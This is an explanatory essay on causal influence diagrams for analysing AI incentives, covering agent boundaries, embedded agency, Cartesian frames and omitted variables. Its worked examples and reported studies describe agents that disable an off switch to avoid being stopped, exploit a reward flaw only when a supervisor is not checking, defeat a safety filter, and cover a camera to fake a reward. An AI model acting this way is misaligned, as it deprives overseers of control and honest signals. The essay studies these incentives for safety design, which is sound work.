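# Limits of causal influence diagrams: the agent boundary, the choice of variables and the discovery of agents from data

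## What a causal influence diagram is and what it takes as given

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows the choices open to an agent, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, and the chains of cause and effect that connect them. AI safety researchers use CIDs to work out what an AI system has an incentive to observe or control, sometimes before anyone has built the system. For example, a developer might want to know whether an article recommender would gain by changing its readers' opinions, or whether a robot would gain by interfering with its own sensors. The diagram's arrows are often enough to answer such a question, without the exact probabilities or the system's code.

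The method works only if the diagram is correct. The person who draws it has to decide which variables matter, which of them affect which others, and where the agent ends and its environment begins. Most of the method's limits come from those decisions.

### Structural causal models

A CID builds on the structural causal model (SCM), a format developed mainly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the variables that directly cause it (its parents) and a random noise term. When the model is drawn, an arrow runs from each parent to its child. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so the drawing is a directed acyclic graph. The noise terms stand for whatever the modeller has left out. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which set out the main definitions used here, requires these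 terms to be independent of each other. This is a strong assumption, because an omitted variable that affected two of the included ones would normally make their noise terms dependent.

An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its equation, from outside the model. The notation do(X = x) means that the modeller replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A soft intervention replaces it with a different equation. In both cases, the change can spread only along the arrows, from causes to effects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. Locking the lecture hall would reduce attendance and might change test results, but it would not put the lecture online. Someone who saw an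 empty hall, however, would have good reason to suspect that the lecture was online. Incentive analysis needs to distinguish predicting the effects of an intervention from drawing conclusions from an observation, because what matters to an agent is what its choices cause.

### Decisions, utilities and information

A CID has three types of node. Chance nodes represent features of the environment, such as the weather or the state of a floor. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes hold the numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Papers usually draw decisions as squares and utilities as diamonds.

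An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that the parent causally influences the child and appears in the child's equation. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the parent's value when it chooses, and many authors draw these "information links" with dotted lines. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Causal arrows run from sunshine to the measurements, and information links run from the measurements to the answer. The missing arrows are also factual claims that could be wrong. No arrow runs from sunshine to the answer because the system doesn't observe sunshine directly, and none runs from sunshine to the utility because the developers who score the answers don't observe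 it either.

A decision node has no equation until the agent supplies a decision rule, which maps whatever it observes at that point to an action, possibly with some randomness. The agent's decision rules together make up its policy. The analysis assumes that the agent picks a policy that maximises expected utility. Once it has done so, the decision node has an equation and the diagram becomes an ordinary SCM, in which the usual interventions make sense. The equations and decision rules are not themselves nodes here, but later versions of the theory add them as "mechanism variables". Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, admit that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption. They defend it as the limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent, and so as a guide to what an agent is striving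 towards.

### A cleaning robot

Suppose a robot makes a single decision D, whether to clean a dirty floor or do something else. The decision affects S, how dirty the floor is afterwards. S determines the camera image O, and a program computes the reward U from the image. The diagram is a single chain, D → S → O → U.

| Node | Type | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| D, what the robot does | Decision | None: the robot chooses "clean" or "something else" |
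| S, dirt on the floor | Chance | No dirt if the robot cleans and the cleaning succeeds (probability 0.8); otherwise dirt |
| O, camera image | Chance | Shows dirt exactly when there is dirt on the floor |
| U, reward | Utility | 1 if the image shows no dirt, otherwise 0 |

No arrow enters D, so the robot chooses without any information and its decision rule is a probability p of cleaning. The expected reward is 0.8p, so the best rule is to always clean, which gives an average reward of 0.8.

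Replacing the camera with one that errs one time in ten would be a soft intervention on the image, O. The expected reward would then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for cleaning and 0.1 for doing something else, so the robot would still clean. If a technician instead fixed the image permanently at "no dirt", the reward would be 1 whatever the robot did. Fixing the image would not itself change the floor, since no arrow leads from O to S.

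### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to utility. In the formal definition from *Agent Incentives*, X(d) is the value that X would take if the agent chose d, and U[X(d)] is the utility that would result if X took that value while all the other equations ran as usual under the agent's actual policy. Given what the agent has observed, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative choice d makes the expected value of U[X(d)] differ from the expected value of U.

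The optimal robot cleans and expects a reward of 0.8. To test S, we suppose that the floor is in the state it would have been in had the robot done something else. The floor is then dirty, the image shows dirt and the reward is 0. Since 0 differs from 0.8, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the floor. To test O, we let the robot clean and the floor respond normally, but replace the image with the one that would have followed had the robot done something else. The reward is again 0, so the robot also has an instrumental control incentive on the image.

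The diagram alone would have been enough to find both candidates. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision CID admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision D to a utility node through X. If no directed path leads from D to X, then X(d) equals X for every d. If none leads from X to a utility node, then changing X does not affect utility. In either case the two expectations are equal. Conversely, they show that for any graph with such a path, one can choose equations under which the incentive appears.

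A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, while a path only makes it possible. If the robot's brush had worn away so that cleaning never worked, the graph would look the same, but the robot would have no incentive on S or O. Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that graphs can overstate incentives in this way, but they cited Christopher Meek's proof of a related result for causal graphs, that almost all probability distributions that fit a graph have the dependences it permits. They thought the result would probably carry over to incentives. The graph also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

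To illustrate the criterion, suppose that cleaning makes a noise that affects nothing else in the diagram. Every optimal robot will be noisy, but the noise is a side effect, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose too that a dog sometimes brings in mud, which affects the floor. The robot would get more reward without the mud, but it can't affect the dog, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the mud either. Decision analysts would say that the mud has positive "value of control", meaning that a decision-maker who could set it would do better.

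The 2019 paper treated value of control as an incentive by itself. Carey and colleagues objected that, by this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it has no way to do so. Their narrower definition, which became the instrumental control incentive, predicts behaviour better if the diagram is right, but it also depends more on the arrows that leave the decision node. The 2019 paper had warned that a model is often only an approximation, and gave the example of a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves can run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to change its own reward, and few modellers would have thought to include that path in the diagram.

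In the robot's diagram, the incentive to change the image looks harmless. The reward depends on the image and not on the floor, but the robot can change the image only by cleaning the floor, so a robot that pursues the image does what its owner wanted. This would no longer follow if the diagram left out a variable through which the robot could act on the camera.

### From decision analysis to AI incentives

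Influence diagrams predate their use in AI safety. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), their inventors, Howard and Matheson, date them to the mid-1970s and describe them as a replacement for awkward work with decision trees. A tree needs a branch for each combination of outcomes, so ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 end points, where an influence diagram has ten nodes. The original paper, *Influence Diagrams* (2005 reprint), presents the format as one that computers can process and people without technical training can read.

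In an ordinary influence diagram, an arrow into a chance node means only that one variable is relevant to the probability of another, so it need not be causal. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), a 1994 conference paper whose online copy is dated 2013, illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, the chance of winning is one half whether the person bets heads or tails, so no arrow is needed from the bet to the win. Yet on any particular toss, the bet determines whether the person wins. Heckerman and Shachter therefore defined a "causal influence diagram" as one in which, once a node's parents have their values, changing a decision cannot alter that node any further. This definition requires an arrow from the bet to the win.

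They treated causation as relative to the available decisions. In one of their examples, smoking is a cause of lung cancer, but genotype also counts as a cause only when a therapy that can alter genes becomes an available decision. Their later journal paper, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, presents this relativity as an advantage because it makes causal claims more precise.

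Everitt and his co-authors adopted the name but strengthened the condition: they take every arrow between non-decision variables to be causal, including arrows among variables that no decision can affect. They do this so that they can ask how an agent would respond if something upstream of its choice were different. Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people make good decisions, whereas *Agent Incentives* uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do when training optimises it for an objective.

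The first papers of this kind came out in 2019. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presented the leading proposals for safe advanced AI in a common notation, so that readers could compare their objectives and causal assumptions. The other 2019 paper, on agent incentives, applied the method to question-answering systems. When people act on an answer, they change the world, which then determines whether the answer was correct. This path from answer to world to reward means the system might gain from a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that frightens off a company's investors.

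Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy that depends on a coin toss. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is zero regardless. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system earns reward for accuracy. The diagrams show why this should work. On heads no arrow enters the reward, and on tails no arrow runs from the answer to the world, so the path is broken in both cases.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces a parallel line of work on games with several agents back to Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. It also lists more recent uses of the combined framework, such as defining honesty, deception and manipulation in AI systems.

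### What the modeller has to supply

According to Everitt, Carey and colleagues in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a CID specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the limits on its information. All of this has to be in place before anyone can look for a path in the diagram. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same starting point for causal diagrams in general. An engineer adds the variables as nodes, and the learning agent then works from the assumptions built into the diagram. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on personal AI assistants, likewise says that incentive analysis with CIDs describes what an agent has an incentive to do "given a causal graph".

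Choosing the variables takes care. Decision analysts use a thought experiment called the clarity test, which Heckerman and Shachter recommend. A variable is well defined if a clairvoyant who knew the past, present and future could state its value. "Dirt on the floor" fails the test because it doesn't specify how much dirt counts, whether the floor includes the area under the sofa, or at what time to look.

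The modeller also has to specify which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, and the equations do not determine this. Once the robot has adopted its decision rule, the diagram is an ordinary SCM in which D is one more variable with an equation. Calling D a decision adds the claim that its equation is there because it leads to high reward. In a footnote, the 2019 paper on agent incentives connects this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical stance, which explains a system by its mechanics, and the intentional stance, which explains it by its goals. Two years later, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* still listed a clearer meaning for decision and utility nodes as future work.

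The arrows in a CID are also fixed, which makes it a poor fit for situations where the outcome of one event determines which later variables affect each other. Incentives can depend on what an agent believes about its environment as much as on the environment itself, and a basic CID does not represent those beliefs separately.

Defenders of the method have a fair answer to part of this, which is that nobody can infer incentives without some causal assumptions, so people who don't draw a diagram usually rely on an implicit one. People can often guess the rough structure of a situation even when they have no idea of the probabilities. When the structure is in doubt, the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several candidate graphs, although this helps only if one of them is right.

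*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the modeller must know the causal relationships between the variables. Everitt and colleagues add that all causal models share this difficulty, but that it is partly relieved in incentive design, where the relationships often follow from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. This holds for part of the robot's diagram. Its designers wrote the program that turns images into reward, so they know that an arrow runs from O to U and that no other arrow enters U. They also chose the commands the robot can issue. But no design choice guarantees that the robot can affect the image only by way of the floor. That depends on what a moving machine can do in a room with a camera, and the incentive on the image is harmless only if the robot has no other way to affect it.

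## The decision node as a fixed boundary between agent and world

In the cleaning robot's diagram, the dirt on the floor, the camera image and the reward each have their own node. The robot has no node of its own, and everything that makes it choose one action over another, including its processor, its software and the battery that powers them, is inside the single square marked D. Arrows into the square can only represent information, and arrows out of it represent the effects of the chosen action.

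Anyone who draws a decision node assumes, intentionally or not, that the agent and its environment are separate and interact only through designated observations and actions. This assumption is called a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances.

### What the square leaves out

A flat battery or an overheated chip could stop a real robot from cleaning. The diagram cannot represent such a cause, because an arrow from the battery to D would be an information link. The analysis also assumes that the agent can adopt any decision rule without using time or energy. If the robot chose between two actions after seeing an image of 100 black or white pixels, there would be 2^100 possible images and 2^(2^100) possible deterministic rules. The analysis assumes that the robot finds the best of them.

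The graph does not include that assumption of optimality either, so the modeller has to add it separately. Two people could draw the same graph but define optimality differently, one comparing actions by what they cause and the other by what they are evidence for.

Decision theorists disagree about whether the special node shapes do any harm. Critics say that squares and diamonds encourage people to think of choices and goals as different in kind from ordinary events, although a robot's choice is an event in a circuit. Ideally, a reader could recognise an agent from the model's structure alone. Defenders say that labels remove an ambiguity. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor has already filled a box according to its forecast of what the player will do. A graph with only one kind of node does not show whether the player can set her action or the forecast, and a square around the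 action does. Defenders add that some systems choose by imagining where different actions would lead, while a thermostat merely reacts, and that it is reasonable to mark this difference. However, the label is only useful to a reader who already knows where the agent is.

### Agents that are part of their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the main detailed account of what a Cartesian boundary omits. It criticises assumptions of the standard theory of rational action in general, and a CID shares those assumptions.

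Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to improve. They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Their formal example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of those environments.

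Emmy differs from Alexei in four connected ways: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of parts similar to those of her environment.

The problem with channels is easiest to see when an agent has copies. Suppose two robots run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, and each can share a charger or hog it. If both share, each gets 3. If both hog, each gets 1. If only one hogs, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A diagram with one decision node per robot allows all four combinations. In that diagram, hogging gets a robot 1 more whatever the other does, so both hog and each gets 1. But the two runs cannot differ, so only the outcomes (3, 3) and (1, 1) are possible. If the diagram instead has a single decision node for the shared program, sharing is the best choice. Demski and Garrabrant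 observe that whether an agent seems to control one copy or both depends on where it draws the boundary around itself.

An agent like Emmy is smaller than her environment and can't store an accurate model of it, so the true world is not among the hypotheses she considers. Standard Bayesian learning starts with a large set of possible worlds and eliminates those that conflict with observation. It loses many of its guarantees when the true world is missing from that set. A basic CID avoids the issue by assuming that the agent's policy is optimal for the equations in the diagram.

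Self-knowledge can also leave the expected value of an action undefined. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. The usual way to calculate the expected value of taking the $5 is to condition on that action, which here requires dividing zero by zero.

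An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10. It searches for proofs of what it would receive for each action, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P had a proof, the program would find it given enough time and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the $10, and logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if the program can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. Given enough time, it therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

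This choice is easy to analyse with a CID. The modeller sets D to "$5" and then to "$10", compares the payoffs, and finds that $10 is better. An intervention replaces whatever rule the agent has, so it doesn't matter how certain anyone is of what the agent will do. Here the Cartesian boundary makes the comparison possible, but with the two robots the same operation gives a misleading answer, because setting one robot's action leaves the other's unchanged.

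The remaining two features, self-improvement and being made of ordinary parts, both mean something can change the agent. The agent might change itself by rewriting its goals, but the simplest case is a physical fault.

### Information and force

Suppose the robot always succeeds when it cleans, so that utility is 1 if it cleans and 0 if it doesn't. In one run out of ten, a fault E in the motor controller leaves the robot idle, whatever its program selected. The robot's maximum expected utility is therefore 0.9.

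Someone used to ordinary causal graphs would probably draw an arrow from the fault to the action, E → D. In a CID, however, that arrow means that the robot knows whether the fault has occurred when it chooses. The best rule available to it is to clean whether or not there is a fault, which gives an expected utility of 1, so according to the diagram the fault makes no difference.

Changing the probabilities wouldn't help. An ideal agent can ignore anything it observes, so an extra information link can never reduce the best expected utility it can reach. A broken wire can reduce it, so an information link is the wrong way to represent anything that forces the agent's action.

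The fix is to separate the action the robot selects from the action it executes. D remains the selected action, and a new chance node X represents the executed action. X equals D when there is no fault and "idle" when there is one.

| Diagram | What the arrow from E means | Best rule | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| E → D → U | The robot observes the fault | Always clean | 1 |
| D → X → U, with E → X | The fault changes what the robot does | Always select "clean" | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

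The difference affects incentives as well as the forecast of utility. Suppose that before each run the robot can give up 0.05 of utility to have a technician remove any fault. In the first diagram, calling the technician reduces expected utility from 1 to 0.95, so the robot has no reason to do it. In the second, calling raises expected utility from 0.9 to 0.95. Now suppose instead that E is a supervisor who halts the robot in one run out of ten, and that the robot can disable its off switch for the same loss of 0.05. The expected utilities are unchanged, so the incentive to disable the switch appears only in the second diagram, which is the correct one.

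*Discovering Agents* (2022), which develops a method for finding agents by experiment, uses this repair for decisions that a human can override. The decision affects the next state only through a chance node for the potentially overridden action. The paper also criticises an earlier diagram of the same situation, in which an arrow runs from the override to the agent's policy. A reader could take that arrow to mean that the agent observes the override, but the agent observes only the state.

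### How learning algorithms respond to overrides

The earlier diagram comes from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which examines whether agents would learn to resist being overridden. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

Langlois and Everitt start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each step the agent is in a state s, and its policy π gives a probability for each action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. To this model they add P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is actually carried out in state s when the agent has policy π, and they call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.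 P_A can describe an off switch, a damaged motor or a ban on certain actions. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's program before letting it proceed.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several training objectives lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt proved that this is no longer true once something can modify the actions.

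The most direct approach is to try out policies and keep those that earn the most total reward, as evolution strategies do. The resulting policy is optimal when overrides are taken into account. It can avoid overrides by steering towards states where they are less likely, or training can change the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger them.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, instead estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. It looks for values that satisfy

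Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on future reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as it would be with no overrides. Overrides change which actions the algorithm sees during training, but each action's estimated value depends only on what follows when that action is carried out. As long as every action continues to occur in every state, Q-learning converges to a policy that is optimal for a world without overrides.

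Another algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action, which can be defined in two ways. "Virtual Sarsa" samples it from the agent's policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that was actually carried out. It accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, and for some problems its equations have no solution. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to an earlier hypothesis that algorithms that learn from their own current policy would account for overrides and others would not.

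If we ignore discounting, Q-learning would value leaving the robot's off switch alone at 1 and disabling it at 0.95, so the robot would leave it alone. Empirical Sarsa would value these actions at 0.9 and 0.95, so the robot would disable the switch. The misdrawn diagram therefore correctly predicts what a robot trained with Q-learning would do, although it is wrong about the machinery and about how much reward the robot will get. Langlois and Everitt state that their influence diagrams show the causal structure that an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure that generates its data. This is also why their diagram has an arrow from override to policy, because training under different overrides can produce different policies even if the agent never observes an override.

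They tested the algorithms in a small environment where an agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1; in reality, they earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, for a reward of −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. The algorithms learned the policies below in all 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the rules of the environment.

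| Algorithm | First choice | Action in simulation | Selected action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete the task | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest policy that always chose reality and completed the task would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the low-scoring Q-learning agent is arguably preferable, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

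They also used two grid worlds from earlier research. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. A designer would want the agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky, but none of the four algorithms did both. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

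A designer could get both results from Q-learning by moving the boundary. Q-learning ignores the whisky because it records the action the agent carried out, including any stumbles. If it recorded the action the agent selected, stumbling would count as part of the environment's response, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. The off switch could stay on the agent's side of the boundary, as a modification of the action. This works only if the modification depends only on the action probabilities in the current state, so it would not cover a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

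These demonstrations are small, and the convergence proofs apply to algorithms that store a separate value for every combination of state and action, which large neural networks do not do. The demonstrations still show that adding the missing physical node does not guarantee a correct prediction of behaviour. The modeller also needs to know what the training algorithm counts as an action.

### Is the boundary a defect?

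One reply to the embedded-agency objection is that every causal model leaves something out. An SCM uses noise terms to represent omitted causes, so the robot's diagram doesn't have to explain why a dog came in with muddy paws. If an omitted cause turns out to matter, the modeller can add it, as with the fault.

This is a good defence of particular diagrams, but a decision node differs from a noise term. A noise term represents ignorance, and the modeller gives it a probability distribution. For a decision node, the modeller assumes that whatever is inside will produce the best available action. If the modeller leaves a fault inside the node, the analysis treats the robot as if it had no fault, rather than treating the fault as random error. Adding nodes moves the boundary but doesn't remove it. The modeller could take the motor controller out of the decision node, then the memory, then the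 processor, but something that chooses has to remain inside. Otherwise the diagram would be an ordinary SCM, with no agent whose incentives the modeller could analyse.

Defenders can also point out that a CID describes the agent from the outside. The puzzle of the two banknotes arises for an agent that reasons about itself, but the person who draws the diagram is not part of it and can compare the robot's actions without paradox. A CID can be useful for this comparison even if the agent could not use it to reason about itself, and the division into agent and environment works well enough for a robot vacuum cleaner.

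The reply is convincing where the agent's view of the boundary doesn't affect what it does, but in the case of the two robots at the charger, it does. A program that regards its copy as a separate agent will hog the charger, and one that regards both robots' actions as a single choice will share it. An outside observer can't predict the result without knowing which kind of program it is, and a diagram with one decision node per robot already assumes it is the first kind.

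### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a notation for moving the boundary between agent and world, based on a framework that Garrabrant had published online the year before. A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment. It consists of a set A of actions the agent can take, a set E of states the environment can be in, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of action and state. It can be written as a matrix, with a row for each action and a column for each state of the environment.

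In the frame below, for example, the agent is the robot's program, and the robot's faulty motor controller is part of the environment.

| | Controller obeys | Controller is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Program selects "clean" | Clean floor | Dirty floor |
| Program selects "idle" | Dirty floor | Dirty floor |

The program can ensure that the floor stays dirty, but not that it gets clean. If the controller is counted as part of the agent, this larger agent has four actions, one for each combination of the program's choice and the controller's state, and the environment has only one state. One of the four actions gives a clean floor and the other three leave it dirty. Garrabrant and colleagues regard actions with identical results as duplicates, so the four reduce to two, "get the floor clean" and "leave it dirty". *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial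 Simulations* (2024) uses a related idea of Garrabrant's, the set of properties that an agent can both ensure and prevent. A clean floor is such a property for the larger agent but not for the program.

Each combination of program choice and controller state has the same result in both frames, so the physical facts are the same and only the boundary differs. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving a choice from the agent into the environment "externalising" and the reverse "internalising". In these terms, the arrow E → D was a mistake because it gave the smaller agent power over the result that only the larger agent has.

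Externalising part of an agent leaves a multiplicative subagent, such as one member of a team whose colleagues now count as part of the environment. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options. Suppose a driver can take a seaside road, worth 1, 5 or 7 to her depending on the weather, a highway always worth 5, or a country road always worth 6. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self. Any subagent can provably be obtained by first restricting the agent's options and then externalising some of what remains.

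Cartesian frames keep the boundary, since the agent in each frame is still formally separate from its environment and free to choose any of its actions. *Informal Safety Guarantees* describes the frames as a dualistic division of a world in which the agent is nonetheless embedded. Their advantage over a single CID is that one world can have many frames, with exact relations between them.

Cartesian frames also contain less information than a CID. A frame has no causal arrows, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for future work, so the matrix above can't show that the controller sticks one time in ten and can't be used to calculate whether the robot would gain by calling a technician. The definition gives no reason to prefer one frame to another. Someone who wants to predict what a trained robot will do has to choose on other grounds, such as whether its training algorithm recorded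 the commands its program sent or the movements its motors made.

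## The fixed list of variables and arrows

Wherever the modeller draws the boundary of the cleaning robot, the diagram represents the world outside it using only the variables the modeller listed, which are the dirt on the floor, the camera image and the reward. If the robot can act on something that isn't on the list, the incentive analysis can be wrong even if every arrow in the diagram is correct.

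### A covered camera

Suppose the robot can drape a cloth over the camera. The program that computes the reward then finds no dirt in the image and outputs a reward of 1. The original diagram, D → S → O → U, treats covering the camera as just another way of not cleaning. The floor stays dirty, so by the diagram's equations the image shows dirt and the reward is 0. Cleaning is worth 0.8, so the analysis predicts that the robot will clean.

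We now add a chance node T for whether the camera is covered, with arrows D → T → O. The image shows dirt only if the floor is dirty and the camera is uncovered.

| What the robot does | Expected reward without T | Expected reward with T |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Covers the camera | 0 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The best action is now to cover the camera. To test for an instrumental control incentive on T, we assume the robot covers the camera but give T the value it would have had if the robot had cleaned. The camera is then uncovered, the floor is still dirty, and the reward is 0 instead of 1. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on T.

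With the new node, the robot also no longer has an incentive on the floor, although the path D → S → O → U is still in the graph. If the floor were in the state that cleaning would have produced, the covered camera would still show no dirt and the reward would still be 1. The robot has an incentive on the image in both diagrams, but in the new one that incentive is no longer harmless.

An incentive on T can exist even if the robot leaves the camera alone. Suppose the cloth slips off half the time. Trying to cover the camera then has an expected reward of only 0.5, so the robot cleans for 0.8 instead. If it cleaned but T took the value that an attempt to cover the camera would give it, the expected reward would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is more than 0.8. The robot would therefore benefit from a covered camera, but its attempts to cover it would fail too often to be worthwhile. With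 a reliable enough cloth, it would cover the camera instead of cleaning, and designers who use the diagram without T would have no warning of this.

The path criterion applies only to variables in the graph. If T is missing, the criterion gives no verdict on it, which a reader could easily take to mean that there is no incentive. If every arrow in an incomplete diagram is real, a path in it corresponds to a path in the complete diagram, so the incentive is still possible. But the incomplete diagram may also lack paths that exist in the world. The criterion is most useful for ruling incentives out, which requires a complete diagram.

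The modeller can treat the dog that brings in mud as part of the noise in the floor's equation. This doesn't work for the cloth, because the agent can influence it, and a noise term has the same probability distribution whatever the agent decides.

### When a variable can be left out

Leaving a variable out is sometimes a reasonable choice. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues explain that once the facts are settled, a modeller can still choose to split one variable into several, merge several into one, or leave some out. Their diagram of reward modelling, a method in which a system learns what people want from their feedback, omits the learned reward model to keep the drawing simple.

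A modeller can safely remove T from the robot's diagram by substituting its equation into the equation for the image. The new diagram has the chain D → S → O → U and an extra arrow, D → O. It gives the same expected rewards as the diagram with T. It can't be used to answer questions about T, but the extra arrow shows that the robot can change the image without changing the floor. The original diagram was wrong because it left out T without adding this arrow.

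Some variables can't be removed in this way. Everitt and colleagues give the example of human preferences in reward modelling. Nobody observes these preferences directly, but they make one piece of feedback informative about the next. Suppose the robot's owner cares about either the kitchen or the hallway, with equal probability. The robot cleans one room a day and gets a reward of 1 if the owner approves. The owner's comment on the first day reveals the preference, so the robot can expect a reward of 1 on the second. In a diagram without the preference, the two comments would be independent, so the first would be useless and the robot would expect only 0.5 on the second day. An arrow from the first comment to the second would restore the correlation but misstate the cause, because changing the first comment wouldn't change what the owner wants.

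Substitution generally works if the remaining noise terms are still independent. They are if the omitted variable affects only one other variable, or if its parents determine its value exactly. If it has its own noise and affects two other variables, those two would share that noise, which the definition in *Agent Incentives* doesn't allow. A modeller also can't substitute a variable that the agent observes into the decision, because a decision node has no equation until the agent supplies one. Removing such a variable would take information away from the modelled agent.

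Merging variables causes less obvious problems. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, a single node represents the whole state of the environment at each step. Everitt and colleagues also draw a version that splits this node into one for the ordinary state and one for the reward function, because a physical system computes the reward and the agent may be able to alter that system. Both diagrams can be accurate, but in the first, the same path from action through state to reward represents both improving the world and tampering with the reward function. The robot's diagram would have the same problem if the modeller merged the floor and the camera's cover into one node, "state of the room". The robot would have an instrumental control incentive on the room, but the graph wouldn't show whether it would gain by cleaning the room or by covering the camera.

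Everitt and colleagues present this as a trade-off between showing details and the big picture. In a safety analysis, the details worth keeping are those that distinguish the ways of earning reward that designers want from the ways they don't.

### Missing and changing arrows

A diagram can contain all the right variables but lack an arrow between two of them. Suppose the robot can clean loudly or quietly, and either way it succeeds with probability 0.8. The noise of loud cleaning keeps the dog out, but after a quiet clean there is a 0.25 chance that the dog comes in and muddies the floor. Loud cleaning is therefore worth 0.8 and quiet cleaning 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the noise. It would never use the quiet mode, even if its designers had added it for the neighbours' sake. If the diagram has no arrow from the noise to the floor, it gives both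 modes the same value and wrongly rules out this incentive.

A missing arrow is easier to find than a missing variable, because the modeller already has the variables at both ends. According to Everitt and colleagues, there should generally be a directed path from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention that changes X could affect Y. To test for a path from the noise to the floor, someone could play a recording of the noise in a quiet house and see whether the floor changes.

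A similar test can sometimes reveal a missing variable. The tester keeps the floor dirty, varies what the robot does, and checks whether the image changes. This reveals the cloth only if one of the actions tried is covering the camera. A tester who only had the robot stand still would find nothing wrong. A complete diagram therefore needs a complete list of actions as well as nodes.

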